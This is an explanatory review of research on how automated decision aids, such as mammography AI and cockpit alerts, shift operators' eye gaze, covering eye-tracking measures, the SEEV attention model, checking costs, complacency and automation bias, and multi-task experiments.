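# How automated advice changes where operators look on a display

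## Displays, decision aids and the measurement of attention

A decision aid raises alerts, marks places on an image or recommends a decision, but a person makes the final decision. Pilots, air traffic controllers, radiologists and baggage screeners increasingly use these aids with displays that show more than anyone can inspect closely. Researchers in psychology, aviation and medical imaging study whether an aid's advice changes where these people look, and whether that change makes them better or worse at catching the aid's errors.

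In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read the mammograms (breast X-rays) of 150 women, both with and without software that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100. During the reading, radiologists can switch on marks that show suspected soft-tissue lesions as circles and suspected calcifications (small calcium deposits) as diamonds. The software rated the examination of one 72-year-old woman, who had no cancer, as low risk. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, one radiologist's gaze covered 12.3% of the breast without the software and 9.2% with it, and both times the radiologist decided not to call her back for more tests.

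The narrower search did no harm in that case because there was no cancer to find. Whether it was efficient or risky depends on what the software might have missed in the other nine tenths of the breast. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. When the software wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they catch) dropped by 32 percentage points, and they also fixated less.

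From here on, "raw data" means the readings, images or records from which an aid derives its advice. "Verification" means looking at the raw data to test that advice. The "advised area" is the part of the display that the advice points to or is about.

### Where the advice appears

Some aids raise an alert about one instrument among several. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, analysed recordings of students who did three tasks at once on one screen. They held a drifting target inside a square with a joystick, retuned radios on spoken command, and watched four gauges for a pointer that hit either end of its scale. A light above the gauges showed green for normal and red for a fault. The light gave no information about the joystick or radio tasks, but it could easily change how long people looked at them, since anyone who trusted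 the green light could ignore the gauges. With this kind of aid, people may look less at the advised area for minutes at a time, then suddenly look at it more when the light turns red.

A mark is a box, circle or highlight that the aid places on the image or scene itself, as in the mammograms. The advice and the raw data are then in the same place, so an eye tracker cannot distinguish a radiologist who examines the circled tissue sceptically from one who simply accepts the circle. If the aid has missed a lesion, the radiologist has to find it in an area where no mark draws their attention.

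Other aids put a recommendation in a separate panel beside the evidence, such as a proposed treatment next to a patient's record. Reading the panel takes time away from the record, and the operator must deliberately look back at it to verify the advice. This separation is convenient for researchers because the advice and the raw data occupy different regions, so an eye tracker can count looks at each. Real products mix the forms; the mammography software, for example, marks the image and also gives a risk category for the whole examination.

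### Words for depending on an aid

Operators rely on an aid when they leave the raw data unchecked while it is silent, and comply with it when they turn to its alert and act on it. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tie the two to different kinds of error. Compliance should depend on the probability that there is a problem when the aid gives an alert (the positive predictive value), which false alarms reduce. Reliance should depend on the probability that there is no problem when the aid is silent (the negative predictive value), which misses reduce.

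In each session of the gauge task, the light turned red 40 times, 28 times for a real fault and 12 times when there was no fault, so its positive predictive value was 28/40, or 0.70. It missed no faults, so operators could safely assume there was no fault whenever the light was not red. An aid like this is called false-alarm-prone, while one that mostly errs by failing to alert is called miss-prone.

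Researchers can measure compliance and reliance without eye tracking. Wiczorek and colleagues had students judge whether blurred grids of digits contained a 3, sometimes after a red or green cue, and estimated how much evidence each student needed before answering "threat". Compliance was how much a red cue lowered that threshold compared with no cue, and reliance was how much a green cue raised it. These measures are based on students' decisions, so researchers would still need gaze data to tell whether the students looked at the evidence before deciding.

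Complacency and automation bias are harmful forms of dependence on automation. Complacency is checking automation less often than some stated standard requires, so that the person misses its failures. Automation bias is following wrong advice, or missing a problem because the aid did not report it. Researchers had typically treated the two separately, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Because complacency is defined against a standard, a low share of gaze on the gauges would not by itself make a student complacent. A student who never glanced at the gauges under a green light would have lost nothing, since that aid never missed a problem.

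### How an eye tracker works

*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual method of eye tracking. Infrared lights, invisible to the person, make a small reflection on the cornea. A camera films the eye, and software calculates where the person is looking on the screen from the position of that reflection relative to the centre of the pupil. The device in the mammography study was a small unit in front of the monitor with two infrared lights and one camera, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025). The software has to be calibrated by having the person look at a set of known points.

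When a person looks at an image, the eye rests briefly on one spot, takes in most of its visual information there, and jumps to the next. The rests are called fixations and the jumps are called saccades. An eye tracker records only a stream of positions, so researchers have to choose a rule for dividing it into fixations and saccades, and the rules differ. *How massed practice improves visual expertise in reading panoramic radiographs*, a study of dental students, counted any movement slower than 40 degrees per second as a fixation. *A time slice analysis of dentistry students' visual search strategies* gives 75 degrees per second as the speed that marks a saccade. Two laboratories could therefore report different numbers of fixations for the same eye movements.

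Eye tracking also has limited precision. The calibration error in the first of these dental studies was below 0.98 degrees, or about a centimetre on a screen 60 cm away. Researchers allow for this error by enlarging their areas of interest, the regions of a display within which they count looks. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, recorded three radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected nodules, and added a margin of 50 pixels, or about 1.1 degrees, around each lesion. They also lost data; one radiologist's recordings were usable for all 96 correctly marked cases with the boxes but for only 74 without them.

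### The measures, on an invented scan

Suppose a square image, 20 cm on each side, viewed from 57 cm, the distance at which one degree of visual angle spans about one centimetre. An aid has marked a spot near the upper right corner, and the researcher draws a 4 cm box around the mark as an area of interest. The reader makes five fixations:

| Order | Position (cm from left, cm from bottom) | Duration |
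|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4 | 0.4 s |
| 2 | 16, 4 | 0.3 s |
| 3 | 16, 16 (the mark) | 1.0 s |
| 4 | 10, 10 | 0.5 s |
| 5 | 4, 16 | 0.3 s |

Dwell time is the total time that gaze stays in an area of interest, here 1.0 s. That is 40% of the 2.5 s of looking, although the box fills only 4% of the image. Time to first fixation is how long the reader takes to first look at the area, here 0.7 s, excluding the jumps between fixations. This measure needs careful interpretation when readers can call up marks partway through, as in the mammography study, because they may find the lesion before any mark appears.

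Coverage is the share of the image that lies within a set distance of at least one fixation. Gommers and colleagues used a radius of 2.5 degrees. With that radius, each fixation on the invented scan covers a circle of π × 2.5², or 19.6 square cm. The five circles do not overlap, so together they cover 98 of its 400 square cm, or 24.5%.

Dwell shares hide the order of looking. For cockpits and control rooms Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, list measures that keep the timing, such as whether a pilot looked at an indicator after it changed and how long an instrument went without a look. Gaze transition entropy, which Cui and colleagues applied to the gauge task, summarises how unpredictable the next look is. They compute it beside a simpler quantity, stationary entropy, which describes how evenly gaze spreads over the areas:

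Stationary entropy: Hₛ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Transition entropy: Hₜ = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

pᵢ is the probability of looking at area i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that gaze on area i moves next to area j. If an operator divides looks equally among three instruments, stationary entropy is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, regardless of the order. If the operator always follows the same repeating order, every next look is certain and transition entropy is 0. If the other two instruments are always equally likely to come next, transition entropy is 1 bit. In the students' recordings, both entropies fell when the joystick task got harder, so the participants were scanning less widely and more predictably. A low value does not necessarily indicate poor scanning, since a disciplined instrument scan would also produce one.

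### Why coverage depends on an assumption

The useful field of view is the region around the point of fixation from which a person can pick up the information a task needs. It shrinks when the target is small or surrounded by clutter, or when the task is hard. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, cite one study of lung nodules on chest X-rays that put the most effective radius at 3.5 degrees, and another in which detection had dropped by half at 5 degrees from fixation.

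The choice of radius greatly affects the result. The five fixations on the invented scan cover 48% of it with a radius of 3.5 degrees but only 6% with 1.25 degrees, even though the reader's eye movements are identical. If there is a second, unmarked lesion 3 cm below the central fixation, it counts as never looked at with a radius of 2.5 degrees, but as looked at and not reported with 3.5 degrees.

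Published figures have the same problem. Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, compare two studies of radiologists searching chest CT scans for lung nodules. One reported that readers searched 69% of the lung, assuming a field of 5 degrees, and the other reported 26.7%, assuming 2.6 degrees. The chest and breast studies above differ even more. Gommers and colleagues found that unaided coverage averaged 11.1% of the breast, while the three radiologists studied by Matsumoto and colleagues had median coverage between 46.8% and 68.0% of the lung fields. The images were different, and Matsumoto and colleagues also counted every small square that the gaze path crossed, including those crossed when the eye jumped from one point to another.

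Wu and Wolfe therefore trust relative coverage more than absolute coverage. If the same rule gives less coverage with an aid than without, they reason, readers probably did look at less, provided the useful field of view stays the same. An aid might change that field, since a reader who finds the task easier with marks on the image could well take in more at each fixation.

More coverage is not always better. Radiologists look at less of an image as they become expert, and in the CT study with the low coverage figure, their gaze covered about a quarter of the lung but 75% of the nodules. If coverage drops when readers use an aid, they may be searching more efficiently, as experts do, or they may be skipping tissue that a careful colleague would have checked. To tell which, researchers need cases in which the aid is wrong.

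### What gaze cannot show

People can look straight at something without taking it in. In early work on chest X-rays, described by Brunyé and colleagues, Kundel and Nodine classified the nodules that radiologists had missed by where and for how long the radiologists had looked. For about 30% of the missed nodules, the radiologists had made no fixation within 2.8 degrees (search errors). For another 25%, they had made one shorter than 600 milliseconds (recognition errors), and for the remaining 45%, a longer one (decision errors). So in roughly seven of ten misses, they had looked at or near the nodule. The boundary between recognition and decision errors is uncertain, and Williams and Drew cite later laboratory work that put it at about a quarter of the usual value and found little sign that it was sharp.

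Pilots can also look at a display without acting on what it shows. Mumaw and Billman describe an experiment in which researchers put a Boeing 747-400's autopilot into a mode that would stop the aircraft from descending at the planned point. Four of 20 pilots made sure the autopilot was in the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the display showing the wrong mode and did nothing. They may not have registered it, or they may have read it correctly without understanding what it implied. Pilots' minds also wander while they are looking at an instrument, and there is evidence that people look at data that contradict a decision aid and follow the aid anyway.

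People can also notice things they never fixate. A pilot can notice a fast-moving airspeed tape in peripheral vision. According to Williams and Drew, radiologists detected 70% of lung nodules in chest X-rays shown for a fifth of a second, too briefly to search them. The absence of fixations on an item is therefore weaker evidence that an operator missed it than it seems, particularly if the item is large or moving.

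Asking people where they looked is no substitute for recording their gaze. In an experiment by Wu and Wolfe, observers viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places they thought they had fixated. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. Mumaw and Billman advise recording gaze together with what the person does and says, and treating a correct action as the best evidence that every step from looking to understanding succeeded.

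### How the studies compare aided and unaided work

In a between-group study, different people work under different conditions. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had four groups fly simulated drone missions: one with no aid, one with a perfect aid, and two with 60%-reliable aids, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. Because each person works under only one condition, habits formed with one aid can't carry over to another. However, people's eye movements differ a great deal to begin with, and these differences can be mistaken for effects of the aid. Among the three chest radiologists, unaided median coverage varied by 21 percentage points, about twice the average difference between reading with boxes and without.

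A crossover study puts each person through both conditions, with half starting aided and half unaided, so that practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally. Radiology studies usually leave a gap of some weeks between the two readings, called the washout, so that readers forget the cases. "Fully crossed" has a different meaning: every reader reads every case in every condition, regardless of order. In *Detection of breast cancer with mammography*, for example, 14 radiologists each read the same 240 examinations once with AI and once without.

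In a fixed-order design, everyone goes through the conditions in the same sequence, so the effect of the aid is mixed with the effect of order. Matsumoto and colleagues call their study a crossover, but all three radiologists read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. Readings with boxes took 4.9 seconds longer, and some of that could be due to unfamiliarity with the procedure in the first session. The radiologists also looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with boxes. Order is a poor explanation for that result, because practice should have favoured the later, unaided session.

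Whatever their order of conditions, most reader studies also differ from routine practice in how common cancer is. Half of the women in the mammography study had cancer, whereas Brunyé and colleagues put the figure in routine screening at or below 1%. Rarity changes how people search. In laboratory work that they cite, detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Readers who expect cancer in half of the cases may search the unmarked parts of a breast more patiently than they would in routine screening.

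## What theories of attention predict

Expectations like these play a large part in theories of where operators look. One well-known theory from aviation research is SEEV (salience, effort, expectancy and value), which the psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues have developed since 2001. SEEV predicts how operators divide their gaze among the parts of a display. It has no term for a decision aid, so predicting the effect of advice also takes a theory of when operators should check the aid and how experience with it changes their checking.

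### The SEEV model

Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built SEEV into software that simulates pilots at work. Their formula for the pull of an area of interest (AOI) on gaze is:

P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The capital letters describe the display and the task. The lowercase letters are weights for how strongly each property steers the operator.

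Salience (S) is how strongly an event attracts the eye. Gore and colleagues score it from 1, for a change that makes nothing brighter, to 4, for flashing. An instrument on which nothing is happening has no salience. Effort (EF) is the work of moving the gaze, which they calculate as the angle from the current fixation divided by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1. Expectancy (EX) is how often the operator expects the information to change. In turbulence, the horizon line in a light aircraft keeps moving, so the pilot watches it closely. An altimeter that unwinds at a constant rate during a controlled descent is predictable, so its expectancy is low.

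An area's value (V) is found by multiplying the importance of each task by the area's relevance to it, then adding the results. In one example, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8, and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. The main flight display has no relevance to the first task and a relevance of 0.4 to the second, so its value is 0.08.

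The formula can produce numbers above 1, so it is safer to treat P as a score than as a probability. Dividing each area's score by the total for all areas gives its predicted share of gaze. In *Supervisors' Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy*, Bao, Fang and colleagues (2019) do the same in their model of people supervising subway ventilation fans.

Suppose an operator steers a target with a joystick in one area and watches for faults on gauges 18 degrees away. Shifting gaze in either direction takes an effort of 18/90, or 0.2. Salience and effort each have a weight of 0.5, and expectancy and value each have a weight of 1. Steering has an expectancy of 1.0 and a value of 0.6, so its score is 1.5 throughout. The gauges have an expectancy of 0.6 and a value of 0.4. A designer then adds a warning light to the gauges. While the light is green, the operator expects less new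 information from the gauges themselves, so their expectancy drops to 0.2. When the light turns red, it adds a salience of 2.

| Situation | Score of the gauges | Gaze on gauges | Gaze on steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | −0.1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Aid present, light green | −0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| Aid present, light red | 1.0 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.5 | 50% | 50% |

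The result depends heavily on the invented drop in expectancy from 0.6 to 0.2. If the operator knew that the light often missed faults, expectancy might fall only to 0.5, and the gauges would keep about 35% of gaze while the light was green. Gore and colleagues use the rate of events as a stand-in for expectancy, but the pointers move just as often with a warning light as without one, so the model, taken literally, predicts no change in gaze while the light is green. The analyst therefore has to decide how redundant the operator considers the gauges when there is a warning light.

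SEEV has worked well for the purpose Wickens designed it for. Eisma (2021) reports in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction* that Steelman, McCarley and Wickens used it to predict how pilots divided their dwell time in different phases of flight, and that the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) tested an extended version, N-SEEV, against data from 25 studies of how often people miss unexpected events. The extension concerns inconspicuous events away from the point of fixation, and faults that an aid fails to report are often events of this kind.

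### How often an ideal observer should look

The expectancy term draws heavily on the work of John Senders, who in the 1960s calculated how often an ideal observer would need to look at a dial. He asked people to watch four or six dials whose pointers wandered at different speeds, and to press a button whenever a pointer passed a limit. The bandwidth of such a signal, W, is the highest frequency it contains. By the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, reconstructing the whole signal requires at least 2W readings per second. In one of the experiments that Eisma describes, five participants looked at each dial about 2.44W times per second, a little more often than an ideal observer would need to.

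If each look lasts D seconds, a dial with a bandwidth of W Hz takes up a fraction 2WD of the observer's time. With looks of 0.3 seconds, a 0.48 Hz dial takes up 28.8% of that time, and four dials with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz together take up 72%. Adding the 0.48 Hz dial to those four would bring the total to 100.8%, and even a perfect observer would fall behind. If an aid monitored the 0.64 Hz dial flawlessly, the operator would have good reason to stop looking at it. That would free about 38% of the operator's time, which is a good reason to install the aid.

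Senders believed that people vary how long they wait before looking again. He imagined someone reading beside a swimming pool while an infant crawls on the grass. The reader looks up sooner if the infant was near the edge at the last look, was heading towards it, or is an active crawler. Similarly, a sensible operator looks back sooner at a pointer that was close to its limit.

Eisma replicated Senders's experiment with 86 participants and a modern eye tracker. The results were close to the original ones, and there were also signs that effort and salience affected where participants looked. When participants looked from one dial to another, 63.8% of the moves went to the dial directly above, below or beside the last one, compared with 46.7% expected by chance. The task involved no automation, so real observers depart from the ideal for reasons unrelated to trust in automation.

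Even an ideal observer, who needs to look at the 0.08 Hz dial only every 6.25 seconds, would miss a two-second fault signal about two times in three. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki therefore argued in 2000 that, to show that operators are complacent, researchers have to work out how often an ideal observer would have looked and then show that the operators looked less often, because a count of missed failures cannot establish this. Moray and Inagaki also disliked the blame that the word "complacent" carries, and Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their remark that the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

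### When checking pays

Sampling theory tells an observer how often to look at a moving signal. For a single piece of advice, a simpler calculation gives a standard. Let p be the chance that the aid is wrong, C the cost of an error that nobody catches, and k the cost of looking at the raw data, in time or in neglect of other work. An operator who doesn't look loses p × C on average. An operator who looks, and always catches the error, loses k. Looking therefore pays when:

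p × C > k, or equivalently p > k/C

If an error carries a loss of 100 and a look carries a loss of 3, looking is worthwhile only when the aid is wrong more than 3% of the time. If the aid is wrong 5% of the time, not looking loses 5 on average, so the operator should look. If it is wrong 1% of the time, not looking loses only 1 on average. Over 1,000 decisions with that better aid, an operator who never checks lets 10 errors through and loses 1,000, while one who always checks loses 3,000. The operator who never checks has made the better choice despite missing all ten errors, which is another form of Moray and Inagaki's point.

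The rule assumes that a look always reveals the error, but radiologists often look at nodules that they go on to miss. If a look catches only half of the errors, its benefit halves, the threshold doubles to 6%, and checking an aid with a 5% error rate is no longer worthwhile. The quantity p also has to be defined carefully, since on a marked image, for example, it includes the probability that an unmarked target remains. The rule also does not distinguish the reader's interests from the patient's. A reader with a long worklist bears the effort of looking, while a patient bears most of the harm from a missed cancer, so what is sensible for the reader may be bad for the patient.

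SEEV and the checking rule make different predictions about an aid that never errs. Under the checking rule, p is zero, so operators have no reason to look. SEEV adds expectancy to value, so in the invented example the gauges would keep about 17% of gaze even if their expectancy fell to zero, because faults there matter. Bao and colleagues multiply their value term by a measure of uncertainty, which is closer in form to the checking rule. Measuring how often people glance at an instrument that a perfect aid already covers is therefore a useful way to test between the theories.

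Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) developed a fuller standard for judging complacency in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assigned penalties to the ways people could divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable incurred higher penalties in monitoring it, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. In this model, the best sampling strategy is the same whatever the automation's reliability, while under the simple rule operators should check a more reliable aid less often. The same operator could therefore be complacent by one standard but not the other, so the validity of a complacency judgment depends on the standard used.

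### Misses and false alarms

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe use Joachim Meyer's account of reliance and compliance (2001, 2004) to predict how operators divide their attention. When misses weaken reliance, operators should spend more of the time between alerts looking at the raw data and do worse at other tasks. When false alarms weaken compliance, they should turn to alerts later or ignore them.

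Designers usually cannot reduce both kinds of error at once. If they lower the threshold for an alert, the aid misses less and raises more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a steering task and a traffic display with an aid that warned of possible collisions. In each 80-aircraft session with a simple on-off alert, the aid made 20 errors, but the mix differed between their two experiments:

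| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 46 | 58 |
| Alerts that were false | 10 of 46 (22%) | 16 of 58 (28%) |
| Silences that hid a conflict | 10 of 34 (29%) | 4 of 22 (18%) |

With the lower threshold, pilots had less reason to watch the traffic when there was no alert and slightly less reason to believe an alert. They did comply less, and their steering improved. That fits Meyer's account, although the lower threshold also produced 12 more alerts per session, each of which could interrupt steering. Wickens and Colcombe think these opposing effects explain why earlier experiments did not show clearly how the threshold affects other tasks.

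Pilots who no longer trust alerts comply with them less, but they may either ignore the traffic display or study it for longer before acting. Wickens and Colcombe expected false alarms to slow pilots down, but thought the delay might have the benefit of making their judgements more accurate. This extra care is probably less worthwhile when real events are rare. In some air traffic control systems, more than half of all conflict alerts are false, and checking each one thoroughly takes time from other tasks.

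Operators also don't adjust their dependence on an aid as finely as the checking rule requires. Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. Meyer's account predicts the direction in which misses and false alarms shift an operator's behavior, but not that the operator ends up checking the right amount.

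### How habits of not checking could build up

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered an explanation for that kind of persistence. Their integrated model treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same shift in attention. It begins with complacency potential, a person's tendency to monitor automation less closely than the situation requires. This tendency is stronger when the system is reliable and consistent, and when the person has traits such as a favourable attitude to technology.

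The tendency does not always affect behaviour, since an operator with nothing else to do may keep watching a system that seems perfect. In the experiments behind the model, complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. When tasks compete this way, the tendency becomes a bias in how the operator takes in information. The operator may stop looking at some of the raw data, which an eye tracker would detect. Or the operator may look at the data but think too little about them because the aid has already supplied an answer, and an eye tracker would not detect this.

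Either way, the operator knows less about the state of the system. If the aid is right, the operator saves some effort and nothing bad follows, which strengthens the tendency and makes the next check less likely. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this loop to learned carelessness, in which people get used to skipping a precaution because nothing happens when they skip it. If the aid is wrong, the operator may miss a problem that it failed to report (an error of omission) or act on its bad advice (an error of commission). Noticing a failure should weaken the tendency and bring back some checking.

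The loop could be strong because operators may go many cases without an error to correct them. If an aid is wrong 1% of the time, the chance of 50 correct pieces of advice in a row is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so most operators who stopped checking would encounter no errors in those 50 cases. With a 5% error rate, the chance is about 8%. Some of this learning is reasonable, since a long run of correct advice is evidence that the aid is good. But an operator who doesn't check can count an undetected error as another success, and their estimate of p then drifts below its true value.

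The integrated model arranges many findings into a plausible order but does not specify how fast the loop runs or how much one failure slows it. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) offers a rival account. Connectionist models are networks of simple units whose connections change with experience. This one reproduced the basic complacency effect and the effects of task complexity, variation in the automation's reliability, and occasionally handing control back to the operator. If that kind of learning is enough, operators can start missing failures without the overconfidence or self-satisfaction that the word "complacency" usually implies.

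### Is complacency an explanation or a label?

Sidney Dekker, with Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, criticized this vocabulary in papers from 2002 and 2004. They argued that complacency is a folk model, a familiar word that seems to explain an event but only renames it. An investigator finds that a pilot missed a failure, infers that the pilot was complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason for the miss. No observation could count against such an explanation. The objection is strongest against accident reports. According to Aerossurance, the safety specialist Gareth Lock pointed out that a widely used scheme for classifying human factors in accidents lists complacency as an adverse mental state without defining it.

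In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens defended the related concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They argued that researchers can measure these separately from performance and that a large body of experiments supports them. Parasuraman and Manzey responded on complacency itself with a definition that requires both checking that falls below a standard and an observable effect on performance.

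That definition avoids circularity, provided that researchers actually set the standard and record the checking. But it makes the word much less useful to an investigator who knows only that there was a crash and a missed warning. It also doesn't identify the cause, because a person can fall below the standard through fatigue, overload, a badly placed instrument or a mistaken belief about the aid. Eisma avoided much of the dispute by measuring gaze directly. In the dial task, eye movements predicted performance significantly better than SAGAT, a common test of situation awareness based on questioning participants.

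In a 2012 conference paper described by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones proposed replacing "complacency" with two more specific terms, one for failing to perceive a risk and one for perceiving it but tolerating it. Under the checking rule, an operator who underestimates p needs better information about the aid's errors, while one who knows p and still doesn't look may be setting C too low or facing too high a k. Calling both operators complacent would hide the difference between a training problem and a workload problem.

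### Three predictions to test

The first prediction is that operators will look at the advised area. This follows from the salience term in SEEV, since a flashing alert or a bright box attracts the eye whether or not the operator trusts it. Compliance adds a deliberate reason to look. Operators should therefore fixate the advised area sooner and give it a larger share of dwell time when the aid gives advice. They may also cover less of the rest of the display, although a mark could save them time and leave coverage unchanged. Wrong advice should attract gaze about as strongly as correct advice, at least until the operator has looked.

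Gaze may instead move away from the task that the aid has taken over. Lower expectancy, stronger reliance and the feedback loop in the integrated model all suggest this shift, especially when other work is waiting. In *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues had participants divide their time between guiding a robotic arm and managing a spacecraft's air supply. Those whose arm ran on autopilot turned to the air supply more than those who steered the arm by hand, even though the experimenters had told them that both tasks were equally important and that the arm still needed speed control and monitoring for hazards.

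The result gives this prediction some support, with reservations. The study used an autopilot, which carries out the task, whereas a decision aid only advises. Its head tracker recorded which screens participants faced, not their individual fixations. Wickens and colleagues had also begun with a model in which people prefer to switch to easier tasks. When the data showed that harder tasks held attention for longer, they reversed the sign of the difficulty term. The revised model accounted for 96% of the variation across eight conditions, but it was fitted after they had seen the data and needs a new experiment to confirm it. Priority, the nearest equivalent of SEEV's value term, had little effect.

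Advice may also send gaze back to the raw data. The checking rule predicts this whenever p × C exceeds k, and Meyer's account predicts it when an aid that often misses events gives no alert. People should verify more when they know that the aid errs often (higher p) or that an error would have serious consequences (higher C), and less when the evidence takes longer to reach (higher k). These changes distinguish verification from attraction to the alert. If an operator looks at the evidence just as often after the experimenter raises the aid's error rate from 1% to 20% and announces the change, the looks are probably routine or a response to the alert, and the checking rule has failed.

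## Laboratory experiments with several tasks at once

Of these predictions, the easiest to test in a laboratory is that operators look away from a task once an aid has taken it over. Researchers give people more to watch than they can comfortably manage, add an aid for one task, and measure the effect on that task and the others. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) established this design. Over four 30-minute sessions, 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed.

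The routine's reliability stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others. The constant groups caught 33% of the routine's failures and the variable groups caught 82%, with the gap appearing after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught nearly every failure, regardless of the routine's reliability.

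The failures were therefore easy to see for anyone with time to look. The much greater harm from an aid with constant reliability than from one with changing reliability is harder to explain, because people have good reason to check an aid that is always poor. Perhaps the changes helped because a period of frequent failures returned every 20 minutes and reminded people to look.

Parasuraman and colleagues counted detections, so they could not tell whether people who missed a failure hadn't looked or had looked without noticing it. Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the experiment in 2004 with an eye tracker. Participants again monitored less well when the automation was highly reliable, particularly when nobody had explained to them how it behaved. This suggests that some misses came from not knowing when the aid was likely to fail, which better information can correct.

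### A simulated drone with four kinds of alert

Wickens and colleagues recorded gaze and separated the two kinds of error an aid can make. Student pilots flew a simulated drone through one practice leg and nine experimental ones. They circled each target, operated a camera and answered a question, such as which weapons stood on the south side of a building. Along the way, they searched the camera window for camouflaged targets one or two degrees across. They also watched a set of gauges for failures, ten of which occurred during the experiment. If a pilot did not respond to a failure within 30 seconds, the screen flashed red and an alarm sounded.

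One group had no aid, and the other three had an audible alert for failures. The perfect alert caught all ten failures. The false-alarm-prone alert missed one failure and gave three false alarms, while the miss-prone alert missed three and gave one false alarm. The experimenters called both imperfect alerts 60% reliable because each made four errors against ten failures. The experimenters told pilots which kind of error would be more common, but not how often it would happen.

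| | No aid | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze on gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Gaze on camera window | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Gaze on navigation map | 36.7% | 39.2% | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| Gaze on message box | 4.1% | 6.6% | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Time to first look at gauges (busy periods) | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected (busy periods) | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
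| Response time to failures (busy periods) | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Camouflaged targets found (quiet periods) | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

The gaze shares come from quiet periods, when pilots were flying between targets, and the times to first look come from busy periods, when they were inspecting an image. Those times were measured from the alert in the aided groups and from the failure in the unaided group.

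The perfect alert cut the gauges' share of gaze by more than half, and the camera window's share rose by almost nine percentage points. The extra looking did not help pilots find more camouflaged targets. Pilots with the perfect alert still looked at the gauges a little, even though the experimenters had told them the alert was perfectly reliable. SEEV predicts some leftover looking, while the simple checking rule predicts none. The test is weak because pilots still had to look at the gauges after a genuine alert.

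Pilots with the miss-prone alert looked at the gauges more, and at the camera window less, than pilots with no aid. Even so, they detected far fewer failures than unaided pilots in busy periods. When the alert did sound, they looked at the gauges as quickly as pilots with the perfect alert.

Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert took 16 seconds to look, almost as long as pilots with no alert. This was a strong reaction, since only three of the 12 alerts were false. The pilots knew beforehand that the alert was prone to false alarms, which may have added to the delay. In busy periods they detected only 42% of failures, although the alert sounded for nine of the ten, so they must have ignored some genuine alerts or responded too late. False alarms also kept pilots looking at the gauges between alerts, which Meyer's account does not predict. Wickens and colleagues suspect that false alarms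 made pilots distrust the system in general.

Compared with the perfect alert, the false-alarm-prone one delayed pilots' first look by 11.5 seconds and their response by about 18. Wickens and colleagues interpret the difference of about seven seconds as time pilots spent checking the gauges to verify the alert. This subtraction is unreliable because unaided pilots apparently responded after 11.5 seconds and first looked after 19, which is impossible if both averages cover the same failures.

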